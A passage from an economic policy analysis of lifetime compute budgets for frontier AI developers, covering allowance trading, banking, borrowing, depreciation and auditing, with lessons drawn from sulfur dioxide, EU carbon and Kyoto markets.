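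The model fits software progress poorly. If better methods made each FLOP four times as effective, the company would halve its compute under the same formula with k = 1. In practice, AI developers have bought more chips, consistent with the rebound effect. The restriction to inference is a bigger problem for a safety regulator, because a company could use chips left idle by the inference cap for training and research.

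### Why trade is not neutral for compute

Stefan Rahmstorf, one of the German advisers, defended national carbon budgets by arguing that the climate responds only to total emissions. Governments can therefore let firms trade carbon allowances freely, so that the firms that can cut emissions most cheaply make the cuts.

Suppose that twenty firms each hold allowances for 10^26 FLOP, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes as the standard threshold for extra scrutiny. Without trade, none can train a model with more compute than that. If nineteen of them sell their allowances to the twentieth, it can put 2 × 10^27 FLOP into a single model. The total hasn't changed, but the largest possible training run is twenty times as large. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, a twentyfold increase in training compute adds k × ln(20) points. With k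 = 0.168, that is about 0.5 points, nearly as much as the best models gained in a year. Their range for k gives between about 0.36 and 0.6 points.

This depends on the link between one model's training compute and its capabilities. Heim and Koessler consider that link the most important feature of training compute and perhaps the most controversial. They accept that compute would become a less useful measure if scaling laws stopped holding. It would then also matter less who held the allowances.

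Some people might welcome the concentration. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* lists as an advantage of compute thresholds that only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, which keeps the regulatory burden small and well targeted. One buyer is easier to inspect than twenty firms, and fewer laboratories could make a careless mistake. But the buyer gets a model that none of the twenty could have built, and inspection cannot remove the power this gives it over the others. A regulator might allow free trade if its main worry is many firms having dangerous models, but should not if it is worried about how capable the world's most advanced model is.

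Trade would also undo any attempt to spread compute among countries. Under equal shares per person, states without data centres would sell to those with them, and the compute would end up in much the same places as after an auction. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) similarly argue in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that universal basic capital, which gives everyone rights to a share of the income from capital, would stop reducing inequality if people could transfer or accumulate their holdings. A system of tradable permits, such as the one for building chips in the scenario AI 2040, leaves ownership with a few and spreads only the proceeds. A government might accept that if it wants to share income, but not if it wants to share control over powerful AI.

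### Sulfur dioxide and its hot spots

The United States has already run a large market in a pollutant whose harm depends on where it is emitted. Sulfur dioxide from coal-fired power stations causes acid rain and forms fine particles that kill people, often hundreds of kilometres downwind. A 1990 law capped power stations' emissions at about half their 1980 level and, from 1995, let the stations trade allowances one for one anywhere in the country. New Yorkers feared that stations in the Midwest would buy allowances, keep burning high-sulfur coal and create "hot spots" of pollution in lakes and forests to the east.

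Early research found little sign of this. Burtraw and Mansur simulated the market in *Environmental Effects of SO2 Trading and Banking* (1999) and found that trading would slightly reduce the sulfur falling on the eastern states. The biggest and dirtiest power stations could cut their emissions most cheaply, so they often cut more than their allowances required.

Later studies that took account of where people live found that trading had increased the damage from emissions. Henry, Muller and Mendelsohn (2011), in *The Social Cost of Trading?*, compared actual emissions with the original allocation of allowances. Trades had moved emissions from thinly populated areas, where cuts were cheap, towards cities, where they were expensive. This added $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion a year in damage between 2000 and 2007. Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Trading on the Costs and Benefits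 of the Acid Rain Program*, estimated the extra health damage for 2002 alone at about $2.4 billion, compared with the roughly $210 million that the programme saved over a uniform emission standard. The programme was still a success because the cap brought benefits worth tens of billions of dollars a year, but one-for-one trading reduced the net benefit.

Compute trading has two disadvantages compared with sulfur trading. The largest polluters had the strongest reason to sell in the sulfur market, but the largest developers would have the strongest reason to buy in a compute market, because they have the best software, the most customers and the most to gain from a bigger model. Putting all the compute into one model can also produce new abilities, whereas sulfur dioxide does about as much harm from one chimney as from twenty in the same town.

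### Three remedies and what they cost

The tools regulators have for limiting concentration each reduce the benefit of trading. Suppose that an ordinary firm can make a profit of $100 million from 10^26 FLOP, and that the best of the twenty firms can make $300 million from the same amount. Suppose also that a firm's profit per FLOP stays the same however many it uses.

| Rule | Largest possible run (FLOP) | Compute used by all firms (FLOP) | Combined gain |
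|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 1 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^27 | $2.2 billion |
| Free trade | 2 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^27 | $6 billion |
| Holding limit of 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^27 | $2.8 billion |
| Two allowances for every one bought | 1.05 × 10^27 | 1.05 × 10^27 | $3.15 billion |
| Free trade with a per-run limit of 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^27 | up to $6 billion |

A holding limit caps how many allowances one firm can own. Carbon markets already have similar rules. In the market for power stations in the north-eastern United States, no bidder may buy more than 25 percent of the allowances at any one auction. For a lifetime budget, the limit would have to count allowances the firm has already used, or the firm could use up its allowances and buy more. It would also have to treat subsidiaries and close partners as one firm. In the example, the limit allows a run only a fifth as large as free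 trade does, but it also eliminates $3.2 billion of the $3.8 billion that free trade would have added.

A trading ratio makes bought allowances count for less than original ones. At two for one, the best firm can still buy out everyone else, but it can use only half the compute it buys, and almost half the world's compute is lost. That reduces the total as well as the concentration, which a safety regulator may like. A ratio above three for one would end trade in this example, because the best firm earns only three times as much from compute as the others. A regulator would find it hard to choose a ratio that discourages large purchases without ending small ones, so it might let the ratio rise with the size of the buyer. A later US programme for power-station pollution that crosses state lines uses something similar. Stations that push their state's emissions too far above its budget must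 hand in two extra allowances for each excess ton.

Keeping a per-run limit alongside the budget costs the least. The best firm can buy the whole budget, but it must spread the compute over many models no larger than those the other firms could have trained. It loses only any extra profit a larger model would have brought.

The per-run limit still leaves one firm with twenty times as much compute for experiments. By Tadepalli's formula, its software would improve about 3.9 times as fast with the same staff. After a year or two it could train a far better model within the same per-run limit. To prevent this, a regulator would also need a holding limit on research compute, which would eliminate most gains from trade.

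### When a handful of firms do the buying

Thousands of power stations and factories take part in Europe's carbon market, and most are too small to move the price much. Compute has far fewer large buyers. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Not all of them train leading models themselves, but they rent chips to companies that do. Even if a rule limited each firm to a quarter of the allowances, four of these firms could buy the entire supply.

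A single large buyer can hold the price down by buying less. Suppose nineteen sellers each have one block of allowances, and their minimum prices rise in steps of $10 million, from $10 million to $190 million. The buyer earns $300 million from each block. To get all nineteen, it must pay every seller $190 million, leaving a profit of $2.09 billion. If it stops at fifteen, it pays $150 million each and makes $2.25 billion. The sellers earn less, but in this case market power slightly reduces the concentration of compute.

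Buying allowances to keep them from a rival is more worrying. If two firms that compete for the same customers each earn $4 billion, and either would earn $10 billion alone, each would pay up to $6 billion to remove the other. The rival would sell for anything over $4 billion, since that is all its allowances are worth to it. The buyer needn't use them. In a yearly market, the buyer has to pay again the next year, when the rival gets new allowances. A lifetime budget provides no new allowances, so one purchase can remove a competitor permanently.

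To prevent this, a competition authority would need the power to block the purchase, as it can block a merger. Lowering a dominant firm's assistance factor, as Bornstein and Bedi suggest for monopolistic conduct, wouldn't work, because by their theorem a firm given fewer free allowances buys more allowances and computes just as much.

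## Saving, borrowing and expiry of allowances

Banking means keeping unspent allowances for later, and borrowing means using allowances that belong to a later period. Most pollution markets allow banking and restrict borrowing. For compute, banking is the bigger danger, because holders can do more with a saved allowance each year as software improves.

### How firms spread allowances over time

Tom Tietenberg pointed out in 1985 that allowances for a pollutant that accumulates are like a mineral deposit, since using one removes it for good. Under an existing rule named after Harold Hotelling, the price of such a resource rises at the rate of interest. Rubin (1996), in *A Model of Intertemporal Emission Trading, Banking, and Borrowing*, showed that the price of emission allowances follows the same rule if firms can save and borrow them freely.

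Suppose an allowance costs €50 and the interest rate is 5 percent. If traders expected a price of €60 next year, they would buy allowances now and hold them, which would push up today's price. If they expected the price to stay at €50, a firm could borrow an allowance, sell it, earn €2.50 in interest over the year, then buy another for €50 and hand it back. Firms doing this would push today's price down. Neither trade is profitable if the expected price is €52.50. If the price kept rising 5 percent a year, it would be about €81 after ten years.

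A firm cuts a tonne of emissions whenever that costs less than an allowance. It makes the cheap cuts first and leaves the expensive ones for later, so that the money for them earns interest in the meantime. Rubin showed that this is the cheapest way to meet a fixed limit on total emissions. If firms want to borrow allowances but the regulator forbids it, the allowance price rises at less than the interest rate.

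Free banking also weakens the regulator's control over timing. Schennach (2000) showed, in a model of the American sulfur dioxide market, that firms facing a tighter cap later will save allowances from the looser early years. Power stations did this, saving about 30 percent of their 1995–1999 allowances for the stricter phase that began in 2000. Hasegawa and Salant explain in their 2015 review, *The Dynamics of Pollution Permits*, that in Schennach's model many different early schedules for issuing allowances lead to the same emissions, as long as they add up to the same total and always leave firms with enough allowances to cover what they emit.

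### Kling and Rubin's correction

Rubin's result covers the cost of cutting emissions but not the damage they do. Kling and Rubin (1997), in *Bankable permits for the control of environmental pollution*, added the damage and found that firms free to save and borrow allowances would pollute too much early on. If each tonne does the same harm whenever a firm emits it, and cutting emissions costs the same every year, the best policy is to cut by the same amount every year. Firms instead put off the expensive cuts, as Rubin predicted. Hasegawa and Salant note that, by Kling and Rubin's reasoning, such a market could be worse than no regulation.

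Kling and Rubin proposed that regulators charge and pay interest in allowances. At a rate of 5 percent, a firm that borrows one allowance owes 1.05 a year later, and a firm that saves one gets 1.05 back. The borrower in the earlier example now has to buy 1.05 allowances at €50 each, which costs the €52.50 it has earned, so delay brings no profit and the price can stay flat.

This works only if damage rises in a straight line with emissions and doesn't change over time. It also matters less for carbon dioxide, which does nearly the same harm whenever firms emit it. Leiby and Rubin extended the method in 2001 to pollutants that build up, but admitted that the regulator would need to know a great deal about damage and costs. They wrote that a regulator might prefer to issue the right number of allowances each period and allow no saving or borrowing.

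### Europe bars saving, then allows it

The European Union's carbon market began with a pilot phase from 2005 to 2007, and companies could not carry allowances from it into the next phase. The Environmental Defense Fund explains that governments had no record of past emissions, so they could not tell which unused allowances reflected a real cut. In spring 2006, several countries reported that their 2005 emissions had been far below expectations. The price of a pilot-phase allowance fell from €30 on April 24 to €11.50 on May 2, according to IEMA's *Commission reassures on carbon price crash* (2006). The French research institute Ifri reports that the price later fell below €1 and settled under 20 cents in 2007.

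The price of European carbon allowances was low mainly because there were too many of them. *European Carbon Prices and Banking Restrictions* (Alberola and Chevallier, 2007) argues that the ban on saving allowances also helps to explain the low price, which no longer reflected the cost of cutting emissions. A surplus allowance was worth almost nothing because it would soon expire, while allowances for 2008 sold for around €20 for most of 2007.

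From 2008, companies could save allowances from one phase to the next. The financial crisis then cut industrial output, and companies kept the allowances they didn't need. By January 2013 the surplus had reached 2.1 billion allowances, more than a year's emissions (EDF, 2015). The price still stayed at several euros because companies expected to use the surplus eventually.

Europe issued too many allowances both when it barred saving and when it allowed it. The price collapsed when companies couldn't save allowances, but the surplus expired at the end of the phase. Allowing saving supported the price because companies could use the surplus later, but that also meant the surplus lasted for a decade. A regulator that issued too many compute allowances would face a harder choice, because the same amount of compute would produce more powerful AI each year.

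The EU has managed unused allowances through the Market Stability Reserve since 2019. The European Commission explains that it counts them every year. If there are more than 833 million, it holds back part of the coming auctions and puts those allowances in the reserve. If there are fewer than 400 million, it releases some from the reserve. The count for 2025 was 1.02 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes*.

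Since 2023 the EU has also cancelled reserve allowances above a threshold, which amounts to expiry after the fact. It has cancelled more than 3 billion, over two and a half times the emissions the market covered in 2025. Sandbag's *EU ETS review impacts on the market balance* (2026) puts the remaining surplus, including the various reserves, at 1.7 times the 2025 emissions.

Critics attacked the cancellation rule as soon as energy became expensive. In April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop cancelling allowances (European Commission, *Proposal for a Decision of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026)), despite objections from campaigners such as Carbon Market Watch (*Shooting blanks* (2026)). In October, negotiators for the member states and the Parliament agreed to keep the rule but raise its threshold from 400 million to 700 million allowances (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens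 carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026)).

### Britain, Kyoto and Canada

Under the Climate Change Act of 2008, the British government sets a legally binding carbon budget for each five-year period. It can carry any surplus into the next budget or borrow up to 1 percent of the next budget to cover an overshoot. That is about 18 days of emissions, so borrowing can cover only a small overshoot, such as one caused by a cold winter or a counting error. Britain has met all three budgets that have ended and has never needed to borrow.

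Surpluses have caused more argument. From 2013 to 2017 Britain emitted 384 million tonnes, or about 14 percent, less than its budget. Much of this surplus came from the recession and accounting changes. The government's statutory climate advisers recommended carrying none of it forward, but the government carried forward 88 million tonnes.

The Kyoto Protocol let countries save unused allowances from its first period, 2008–2012, without limit. Russia and Ukraine had the biggest surpluses because their heavy industry had collapsed after 1990, Kyoto's base year. By the end of the period, countries held roughly 13 billion tonnes of unused allowances, about a quarter of the world's yearly greenhouse gas emissions. At a summit in Doha in 2012, governments kept the right to save but limited how many old allowances each country could buy, and the EU, Japan and several others promised to buy none.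 These limits and promises left the saved allowances worth very little, although they were never cancelled.

Kyoto also had a form of forced borrowing. A country that exceeded its target had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30 percent. That is much higher than Kling and Rubin's 5 percent, but the penalty affected only countries that accepted a target for the next period. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level, and in 2009 they were about 17 percent above it. Its environment minister said buying enough allowances to comply would cost about C$14 billion. In December 2011 Canada announced it would leave the treaty, and its withdrawal took effect 16 days before the first period ended.

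### What saving does to a compute budget

In Rubin's model, firms save an allowance if its value will grow faster than the interest rate, and an interest rate of 5 percent is enough to influence saving across a whole market. If software becomes six times as efficient each year, the work a compute allowance can do grows by 500 percent annually, and an allowance saved for three years can do 216 times as much work.

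A firm might save allowances for 10^26 FLOP, which the baseline firm could use in about three weeks. These allowances give 10^26 FLOP of effective compute if the firm uses them today, and 2.2 × 10^28 if it uses them three years from now. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, that difference is about 0.9 points, or more than a year and a half of recent progress by the best models.

Few companies save compute today, for good commercial reasons. A model that arrives three years late has to compete with newer ones. If the market value of effective compute falls sixfold a year, the fall cancels what a saver gains from better software, and interest then makes it better to spend at once. Saving is more attractive to holders who care more about what a model can do than when it is ready. These might include a military programme, or a small firm that copies its rivals' methods after they have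 paid for the research. One such holder would be enough to break a limit on capability, so a regulator can't rely on commercial pressure to prevent saving.

The existing proposal with banking, by Bornstein and Bedi, was not designed for this problem. It does not discount saved allowances, and it issues them in units of power, so a saved allowance gains from better chips as well as better software. If computing per kilowatt-hour improves by about a quarter each year, as it did between 2010 and 2018, the combined gain is 7.5-fold a year and more than 400-fold over three years. That may not matter for saving energy, but it would be a problem for a safety regulator that adopted the design.

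Saving is useful when chips arrive late, training runs fail or customer demand jumps. *Using Budgets to Reduce Application Emissions* (Lierse, Moghaddam and Werner, 2026) tested this kind of flexibility in a simulation of software that has to stay within a carbon limit. One version had a fixed limit per second, and another had a budget and could save unused emissions for hours when the electricity was dirtier or the workload heavier. On Germany's grid, where carbon intensity varies with the wind and sun, the budget improved task completion by up to 36 percent. On steadier grids it did about as well as the fixed limit.

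Each simulated period lasted a week, so the simulations showed this benefit without any long-term saving. If software improves sixfold a year, a compute allowance saved for a month gains only about 16 percent. A regulator could therefore allow short-term saving almost freely and still prevent the 216-fold gain from saving for three years.

### What borrowing does

A firm that borrows allowances uses them when each FLOP accomplishes the least. If it repays them one for one, it gives up allowances that would have done six times as much work the next year. This is equivalent to 500 percent interest in effective compute, even without the interest that Kling and Rubin propose.

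Borrowing from future allowances lets a firm build a more capable model sooner. Suppose its allowance is the same every year and it uses next year's along with this year's. It can put twice as much compute into a model, but software progress alone would have doubled its effective compute in about four and a half months. The firm gets its new model that much earlier and then has no allowance left for a year. This could still be attractive in a close race, but the public would have less time to prepare for what the model can do.

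If a budget shrinks sixfold a year, firms can borrow very little. The allowances for all later years add up to only a fifth of the first year's, so a firm that borrowed all of them could raise its first-year compute by 20 percent, which is worth about five weeks of software progress. Borrowing is therefore a greater threat to the regulator than to the capability limit, because a firm that has used up its future allowances has every reason to demand a new budget or to protest publicly as it goes out of business.

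It would be a serious mistake for a regulator to let a firm repay one sixth of an allowance next year for each one it borrows now, even though the terms might seem fair because the two do equal work. Each later year's issue would support a loan as large as the whole first-year allowance, so a firm that borrowed against the next ten years could use eleven times its first-year allowance today.

Kling and Rubin would reward savers and charge borrowers at the same interest rate, which doesn't carry over to compute. A compute regulator has to cut the value of savings sharply and still make borrowers repay in full. It could also set a small borrowing limit like Britain's. A limit of 1 percent of the baseline firm's second-year allowance would be 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP under sixfold cuts, enough to cover an overrun of just under 3 percent on a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

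### Deriving the depreciation rate

Depreciation cuts the value of saved allowances as time passes. Let g be the factor by which software improves in a year, and let a saved allowance keep a fraction d of its value each year. A firm that spends S allowances now gets S of effective compute, measured with today's software. If it waits n years, it has S × d^n allowances left, and each does g^n times as much work. Its effective compute is then

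S × (d × g)^n

Waiting makes no difference only if d × g = 1, so

d = 1 ÷ g

If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a saved allowance shrinks to one sixth of its size each year. After three years 1/216 of it remains, which can do as much work as the whole allowance could at the start.

The regulator should apply the cut often, because a single cut every December would let firms save allowances from January to November without losing any. Spread over the year, the same rate is a loss of about 14 percent a month, which halves a saved allowance in about 20 weeks. The regulator must also cancel the allowances that firms lose. If it sold them again, the buyers could use the full amount with better software.

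American regulators have discounted saved allowances, though less drastically. In a market for nitrogen oxides from power stations in the eastern states, which ran until 2008, firms that drew on savings above a set threshold had to hand in two allowances for some tons. This rule was meant to stop a large stock of savings from causing a burst of pollution in a single summer, when nitrogen oxides form smog. The nitrogen oxide market is closer to the compute problem than carbon is, because the harm came from concentrated use.

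Long gaps between settlement dates can undermine limits on saving and borrowing. Hasegawa and Salant point out that no pollution market checks continually whether firms hold enough allowances. Firms can therefore run short between checks even where the law forbids borrowing. The north-eastern states' carbon market has a three-year compliance period. California's is also three years, but the state collects 30 percent of the allowances owed each year. If a compute regulator checked accounts only every three years, a firm could save its allowances until the last months, when its software would be more than 100 times as good as at the start. To prevent this, the regulator would have to depreciate account balances every month, whatever the settlement date.

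### Why the yearly issue has to shrink as well

Depreciation reduces the value of allowances that a firm already holds, but not of new ones, which are issued each year at full value and used with better software. Issuing fewer allowances each year helps compensate for the better software, but does not affect allowances already held.

The table shows what the baseline firm could do in the fourth year under each combination of rules. The regulator wants to keep the firm's yearly effective compute at its first-year level, which is set to 1. Software improves sixfold a year, and the regulator knows this.

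| Rules | Firm spends each year's issue as it arrives | Firm saves everything until year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant issue, savings keep their value | 216 | 864 |
| Constant issue, savings depreciate | 216 | 259 |
| Shrinking issue, savings keep their value | 1 | 259 |
| Shrinking issue, savings depreciate | 1 | 4 |

Each rule alone leaves a patient firm with 259 times the intended limit. The third row applies Schennach's finding that if saving is unrestricted, the schedule doesn't control when firms use their allowances. Firms in her analysis saved allowances ahead of a tighter cap to keep their costs even. A compute firm would have the same motive, and would also earn a 500 percent return by saving.

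Even with both rules, the saver reaches 4 by combining four years' worth of compute. A firm that trained one model for four years would also reach 4, so depreciation adds no new loophole. To limit the saver to 1, a regulator has to make allowances expire at the end of each year, which brings back the problems of the EU's pilot phase.

Firms can also save by lending to each other. One firm could lend its allowances to another this year and be repaid from next year's issue, which hasn't depreciated. But under sixfold cuts, the borrower's whole issue next year is only a sixth of this year's. If the two firms started with equal allowances, the lender gets back at most a sixth of what it lent, which is what it would have kept by saving the allowances itself. Loans become a problem if the regulator's depreciation is much harsher than its cuts to the yearly issue, or if a small firm lends to a large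 one.

### When the rate is wrong

Suppose software improves 13-fold a year but the regulator depreciates saved allowances as if it improved sixfold. A saved allowance then becomes 13 ÷ 6, or about 2.2, times as useful each year, and about ten times as useful after three years. If software improves only threefold a year, the saved allowance loses half its usefulness each year and keeps only an eighth after three.

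An error in the depreciation rate also changes firms' incentives. If the rate is too low, firms gain by waiting, and those with the fastest-improving software gain the most. If it is too high, all firms use their allowances immediately. Firms know their own progress better than any regulator does, so they will usually notice the error first.

As with the yearly issue, it is safer to overestimate software progress than to underestimate it. Harsh depreciation also hurts firms less than harsh cuts to the issue, because they can avoid the loss by using their allowances in the year they receive them. The regulator could therefore cut the yearly issue sixfold, its middle estimate of software progress, but depreciate savings 13-fold to be safe. If software does improve sixfold, a firm that saves for four years then reaches 1.8 times the yearly limit, compared with 4 times if savings also depreciated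 sixfold. If software improves 13-fold, the firm reaches 18 times the limit instead of 41. Even a firm that never saves would then reach ten times the limit, because the yearly issue would also be too generous.

A regulator could treat large savings as a warning, because a firm that keeps allowances while they lose 83 percent a year probably expects its software to improve faster than that. It could publish total savings each year, as the European Commission does for carbon allowances, and raise the depreciation rate if they grow. The signal would be imperfect, since a firm may simply be waiting for chips. Firms that knew about the rule would also try to keep their balances low, but they would do so by using their allowances on time, which is what the regulator wants.

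### Spending before the deadline

Any expiry date gives firms a reason to use up their allowances before it. Suppose the baseline firm reaches December 1 with a tenth of its first-year allowance left, about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and unused allowances expire at the end of the month. It has already paid for its chips, so even a run with a small chance of success is worth starting. If allowances instead depreciated monthly, the firm would lose about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP by waiting until January, and it could weigh that loss against the value of a better use later.

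Since researchers learn even from failed runs, a December rush could speed up software progress and make next year's budget too large.

Firms would also rush to use their saved allowances before any expected rise in the depreciation rate, as they would before a cut in the number of allowances issued each year. Applying a new rate only to allowances saved after the announcement would prevent this, but older ones would keep depreciating at the wrong rate.

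### When the budget runs out

In the software budgets that Lierse and colleagues describe, an application that uses up its allowance before the period ends stops running until the next period begins. They also built a simple policy that prevents this by forbidding applications to use their allowance ahead of schedule. A lifetime budget has no next period, so if it counts the compute used to serve customers, a firm that exhausts it has to switch off its products. Those customers may include hospitals and government departments.

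Pressure for relief would begin long before the last allowance. Under sixfold cuts, the baseline firm must idle five sixths of its chips in the second year and still pay nearly $1.5 billion a year for those idle chips. Its competitors would be in the same position and would be lobbying the same legislature. The European carbon market shows how quickly requests for relief can extend to the rules on cancellation.

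Biglaiser and colleagues identified the underlying difficulty in 1995. As Hasegawa and Salant summarise it, a regulator that can't bind itself to future rules will want to change its allowances once firms have invested, whereas the best pollution tax has no such problem. Firms can foresee this, and if they expect the regulator to reopen the budget for anyone who runs out, the sensible plan is to use their allowances quickly and ask for more. A firm that economised would have gained nothing, and depreciation would have eroded its savings.

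One compromise is to sell extra allowances at a high fixed price. Economists call this a hard price ceiling if the regulator sells as many as firms want, and a soft one if the supply is limited. In simulations of carbon markets, hard ceilings paired with price floors achieve the same expected emissions at lower cost than soft ones. For compute, a hard ceiling would turn the budget into a tax that rich firms could afford. At $5 per 10^18 FLOP, ten times the auction price assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $500 million. Anthropic spent nearly 20 times that on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. A soft ceiling would still keep a maximum, provided that the regulator sets aside the extra allowances from the original total.

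Who sets the depreciation rates also affects the budget's credibility. Holders with large savings will want slow depreciation, while those that have used up their allowances will want it to be fast. In Britain an independent committee advises but ministers decide, so they were able to carry forward 88 million tonnes against its advice. A legislature could instead let an independent body raise the depreciation rate but require a vote to lower it, because a mistaken cut is harder to undo.

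Penalties are the hardest part of ending a budget, because a holder with no future allowances has none to lose. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol when it faced a penalty that would have been deducted from a target it had not yet accepted. A compute regulator would need to collect something from the holder in advance. Bornstein and Bedi describe deposit schemes for AI companies, in which a company pays before it trains a model and gets some or all of the money back if the model proves efficient or causes no safety problems for a set period. A compute regulator could use a similar deposit and refund it once the holder had stopped within its total. The deposit would have to exceed what the holder could earn from one more large run, and those potential earnings grow as its software improves.

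## Measuring and auditing what has been spent

Before refunding a firm's deposit for stopping within its compute budget, the regulator has to know how much compute the firm has used. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre and repeat the count later, but they cannot tell from the chips how much computing was done months earlier. Electricity bills, cloud invoices and finished models support only a rough estimate. An accurate total requires a meter or log that has run since the first day, and under a lifetime budget any gap in that record affects every later balance.

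### How false totals came to light for CFC-11 and coal

Governments calculate carbon emissions mostly from fuel records, but for some gases they can also check the records against measurements of the air. The clearest case is CFC-11, an ozone-depleting chemical once common in refrigerators and insulating foam. Countries had reported making almost none since 2006, and a worldwide production ban took effect in 2010. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) then reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions were rising.

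Scientists used air samples to detect a rise in CFC-11 emissions. The gas's concentration fell at a constant rate from 2002 to 2012, and then the decline slowed by about half, ChemistryViews reports. Emissions in 2014–2016 were 25 percent above their 2002–2012 average, an increase of about 13,000 tonnes a year, and the most likely explanation was unreported production (Heat Pumping Technologies, *Mysterious rise in CFC11 emissions*). Researchers later used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China.

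The researchers could do this without honest factory records or inspectors on site in 2013 because CFC-11 lasts for decades. Natural processes remove only about 2 percent of it each year, according to the Associated Press (2018), so about nine tenths of the gas released in 2013 was still in the air in 2018.

Atmospheric measurements are a much cruder check on carbon dioxide emissions. In 2015 China raised its coal statistics after a national economic census found consumption that earlier surveys had missed, much of it by small firms. The new figure for 2012 was about 600 million tonnes, or 17 percent, higher than the old one. Burning that much coal releases roughly a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, but atmospheric measurements hadn't revealed the gap because the amount that forests and oceans absorb varies by more than that from year to year.

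Compute auditors can only compare one set of human records with another, and the firms subject to the limit keep most of those records. Even so, the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from an advisory board, lists the amount of compute and its split between training and inference among the things outsiders can verify now or soon. Its suggested methods include human auditors, software that keeps hard-to-falsify records, and mechanisms in the hardware.

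### Verified compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project published the most detailed auditing scheme of this kind, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026). It proposes that AI companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors check the reports. The auditors would have to confirm that the compute they can see was used as the company claims, and that the company has no compute they can't see. Lifland wants the disclosures to slow AI research, but a lifetime budget would need both checks too.

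Dean and Larsen set out the procedure a week later. It starts with the job database described earlier, in which every research job also gets a link to its code and data. When a job runs a finished model, the company logs the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. It also keeps the text, unless it has promised the customer not to.

The company then converts the hours into H100-equivalents and sorts the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, using the definition discussed earlier. It also estimates idle compute, which includes spare chips, downtime and new racks that aren't yet in use.

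The company might publish the results every two weeks and have an outside auditor verify each disclosure. The disclosure would give the breakdown, the method, the chip conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities work, each picked at random with probability proportional to its compute.

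Even a small random sample can expose misfiled compute. Suppose that 10 percent of the compute in the supposedly harmless category goes to capabilities work, and that a reader would recognise any such project from its description. A sample of 30 then has a 96 percent chance of including at least one. If only 1 percent is misfiled, the chance falls to 26 percent for a single disclosure but exceeds 99.9 percent over a year of fortnightly ones. Sampling can't reveal compute that never entered the database.

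Under a lifetime budget, each disclosure would also have to state the running total, and the supporting records would have to be kept for as long as the budget lasts. The company could store its own logs if the auditor kept a digital fingerprint of each fortnight's set, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited them.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel where false statements carry penalties. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and moving as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures. They expect a chief executive and board would check the numbers carefully if they had to stand behind them. Executives could still lie, or staff could deceive their leaders. A company could also mislead without explicitly lying, by renting compute outside the system or stretching the definition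 of harmless work.

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded outside evaluators, who have access much like an employee's. The company had said in September that such evaluators would monitor measures including its compute allocation.

### What a 6 percent error would mean

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic procedure could verify a real slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even during a slowdown. That figure is a projection for a scheme that was only a proposal when they published it, and they write that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

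If the error is 6 percent of all the compute a firm uses, then for the baseline firm, which uses 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP a year, it would be 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or nearly one training run of 10^26 FLOP. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that. At $2 per H100-hour, 6 percent of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 would pay for about five runs of that size.

Honest mistakes would mostly cancel out over time. If each fortnightly disclosure were off by about 6 percent in a random direction, the total after ten years would be off by about 0.4 percent. Deliberate underreporting would add up, because it always goes in the same direction. A firm that hid 6 percent of its compute every year would make a ten-year budget last nearly eight months longer.

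A regulator could charge each firm for the top of its error range. If one firm's records were accurate to within 6 percent and another's to within 2 percent, the second would save 4 percent of its yearly allowances. At the auction price assumed earlier, 50 cents per 10^18 FLOP, this would save the baseline firm about $30 million a year, enough to pay for extensive record-keeping.

A budget that shrinks every year is much harder to audit. If it is cut sixfold each year, the baseline firm's allowance in the fourth year is 1/216 of its fleet's capacity. A measurement error of 6 percent of capacity would be 13 times that allowance. A regulator would do better to have the unused chips switched off, since inspectors can more easily confirm that a building has no power than confirm that it is doing only permitted work.

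David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert who reviewed the field in November, reaches a similar conclusion about treaties in the post *Recent work on AI workload verification*. David judges that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen.

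### The ceiling that chips set

An auditor can also check a firm's logs against its hardware, because no fleet can do more than its chips allow:

most FLOP a fleet can have used = chips × hours × top speed

For the baseline firm, the ceiling is 100,000 × 8,760 hours × 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP per hour, or about 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP a year. The firm reports half of that, which is possible, but a much lower figure would be possible too. According to *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, well-optimised work typically uses 35 to 50 percent of a chip's top speed, and less optimised work can use as little as 10 to 20 percent. If the firm reported 20 percent while getting 50, it would hide 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP a year, and its report would still be under the ceiling.

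The check is much tighter if the regulator counts chip time and converts it into FLOP at a fixed rate, as suggested earlier. The baseline firm's chips can run for at most 876 million hours a year, so the firm could hide compute only by falsely claiming that chips were idle. The 7 percent idle share in Dean and Larsen's example would be about 61 million hours for the baseline firm, or 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP at the fixed rate, which is still enough for a large training run.

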